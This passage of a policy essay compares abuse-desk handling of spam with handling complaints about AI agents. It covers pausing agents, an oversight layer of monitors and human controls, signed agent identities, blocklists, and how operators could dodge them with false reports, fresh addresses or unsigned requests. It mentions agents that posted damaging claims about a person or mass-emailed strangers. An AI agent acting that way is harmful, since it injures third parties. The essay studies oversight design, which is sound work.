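A model developer that runs the model itself can refuse the operator's requests, which would stop every agent that the operator runs on that model, including any that caused no harm. Ana rarely knows which developer to ask. Developers are better placed to receive severe complaints passed on by sellers and hosts, with the account details that Ana lacks. Nobody can recall a model that the operator has downloaded, and Chan and colleagues leave open who should respond to agents that run on private machines.

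Speed matters more than it did for most spam complaints. Suppose the garden centre's agent writes to 2,000 new people every day and its complaint rate stays at 0.4%. A host that gives its customer 24 hours to respond would allow eight more complaints. In the 154 hours that Cloudflare's slower phishing cases typically took, the agent would contact about 12,800 people and draw about 51 complaints. This agent is also slow compared with the one that thanked Rob Pike.

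A desk that investigates before it acts can't keep up with this, so it should take the easily reversed steps first. Within seconds, and on Ana's word alone, software could add her to the list of people the agent must not contact, because a false request loses the operator one potential customer. A report with evidence could justify holding the agent's outgoing messages and posts for a few hours while its other work continues. A person should hear the operator's side before removing the post or closing the account. The same reasoning supports the MAAWG members' preference for unblocking any sender who asked.

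Someone has to build a way to interrupt an agent before a complaint can trigger it. Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight layer", made up of a monitor that flags when an agent needs attention and a control that lets a person step in. It is mainly meant to help users catch errors, but a complaint could trigger it just as well. They also propose separate channels for agents to use a website, so that the site could shut out all agents during an emergency, such as harmful text spreading from one agent to the next, and stay open to people.

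Pausing an agent as soon as someone reports it invites abuse. A rival garden centre could report the agent every morning, and Chan and colleagues say attackers could use false reports to distract regulators from real incidents. Some hosts in Canali's experiment acted on false reports, and that was before software could write a convincing log in seconds. Ending each pause automatically and ignoring people who have made false reports before would both limit the damage. But a desk can only ignore those people if it can recognise them, and a victim who fears retaliation may have good reason to stay anonymous.

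### Who could refuse service, and who else would suffer

Hosts and Internet providers acted on the abuse that cost them money. The garden centre and the company that sold it the agent currently have little financial reason to act on complaints. Chan and colleagues found in 2025 that reporting systems run by civil society groups accepted many kinds of AI incident, but that nothing committed companies or governments to respond.

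Websites are the closest equivalent to the mail companies that refuse messages from a badly run network. Under Meunier and Major's protocol, a forum could block the agent's web address, and other forums could do the same if Ana told them. The protocol includes no way for forums to share opinions about an agent, so somebody would have to run a separate blocklist.

A mail company such as Gmail can require every bulk sender to prove its identity, and reject those that don't, because only other computers connect to a mail server. A website such as a forum can't require signed requests because its human visitors don't send any. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature proves nothing about the visitor, who may be a person or a program. Tests for telling people from software tend to be unreliable, according to Chan and colleagues. If forums punished misbehaving agents only when they signed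 their requests, bad operators would stop signing.

Chan and colleagues suggest rewarding identification instead. A website could let signed agents make more requests or give them a simpler version of its pages. In 2025 they thought there was little time to establish this, because agents still struggled with websites built for people but soon wouldn't. Even then, a website can offer signed agents something that ordinary visitors don't get, such as permission to post automatically. Ana could ban undeclared agents from her forum and give declared ones a section for adverts. Some would cheat, but she could delete adverts posted outside that section without proving that agents had posted them.

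Model developers could put more pressure on an operator than a single forum can, because losing access to the best models hurts and a developer sees all of the operator's agents that use its model. But the developer also earns money from those agents, as the hosting company does from the pill spammer, which gives it a reason not to act. Developers still have some reason to act, since people blame them for agents they don't control, as Anthropic found after the Christmas emails. If one developer refuses an operator, the operator can move to another, or to a model that anyone can download.

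Every form of refusal can hurt innocent people, and the number depends on how widely the blocked identity is shared. If a company signs for a million customers with one web address, a forum that blocks the garden centre's agent also blocks the other 999,999 customers. The protocol also allows separate web addresses under the company's domain, so the company could give each customer its own and the forum could block only the garden centre's. But a blocked customer who can easily get a new address will do so, as spammers do.

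The order that would have spared A2B's customers seems right for AI agents too. Websites should first block the single address and tell the company, then block the whole domain only if the company keeps giving the same customer new addresses. This requires the company to know who its customers are. Chan and colleagues illustrate what can happen otherwise with the case of someone who made music with software, created many fake accounts to play it, and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars.

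Losing an account with a model developer can be harsher than losing a server. The garden centre's owner may use the same account for bookkeeping and customer service, and if the ban is tied to the owner's identity, it would be hard to get around by opening another account. Model developers could easily copy M3AAWG's rule of giving honest customers time to retrieve their data.

Certificates might let good operators stand out, but the certifiers need supervision. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies and often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

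### Whether the precedent is close enough

A sceptic could say that the older system worked only because IP addresses happen to be both compulsory and recorded. Under every proposal for identifying agents, a dishonest operator can decline to take part. The harms can also be harder to judge. Anyone at an abuse desk can open a phishing page and see that it is one, but judging what an agent did may require knowing its instructions, the victim's circumstances and what was said before. Cloudflare acted on most reports of phishing but very few reports of threats. And unlike the shopkeeper with the hacked server, the garden centre's owner can't repair what went wrong, because someone else trained the model.

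The last objection is weaker than it looks, because complaints can be useful without anyone finding the cause, as long as the harm stops. Most customers in the walled garden got rid of Mirai without understanding it. Similarly, the garden centre's owner can take away the agent's blog and its permission to post, and leave the question of its judgement to the developer.

The objection about judgement is correct, but it applies equally to the older system. Hosts have never been good at deciding whether an accusation is true, and an abuse desk for agents wouldn't be either. It could confirm that the post came from the agent, pass on the complaint, save the logs and stop further posts, which is more than Shambaugh got. A court, or the operator acting on conscience, would still have to settle the truth about Ana's plants.

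The sceptic's case is strongest on identification, though the comparison with email offers some comfort because email was also anonymous in practice. At first, signing mail was voluntary and only careful senders did it. It became hard to avoid once a few very large mailbox providers refused bulk mail without signatures. Agents have no equivalent of Gmail that can demand signatures from everyone, but the large platforms where agents open accounts could come closest. GitHub, for example, could require every automated account to name a company or person who answers for it, and close accounts that don't, without checking signatures from its human users.

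The precedent therefore fits best when a business that cares about its reputation runs an agent bought from a company that keeps an account for it. It fits worst when someone runs a downloaded model at home under a false name and intends harm. Some spammers have always worked this way too, using hosts that ignore every report, and other companies block their traffic. How much the older system could help Ana depends on which kind of agent strangers mostly encounter, and nobody has published a count. A complaints database could provide that count if it recorded whether victims could name any responsible company.
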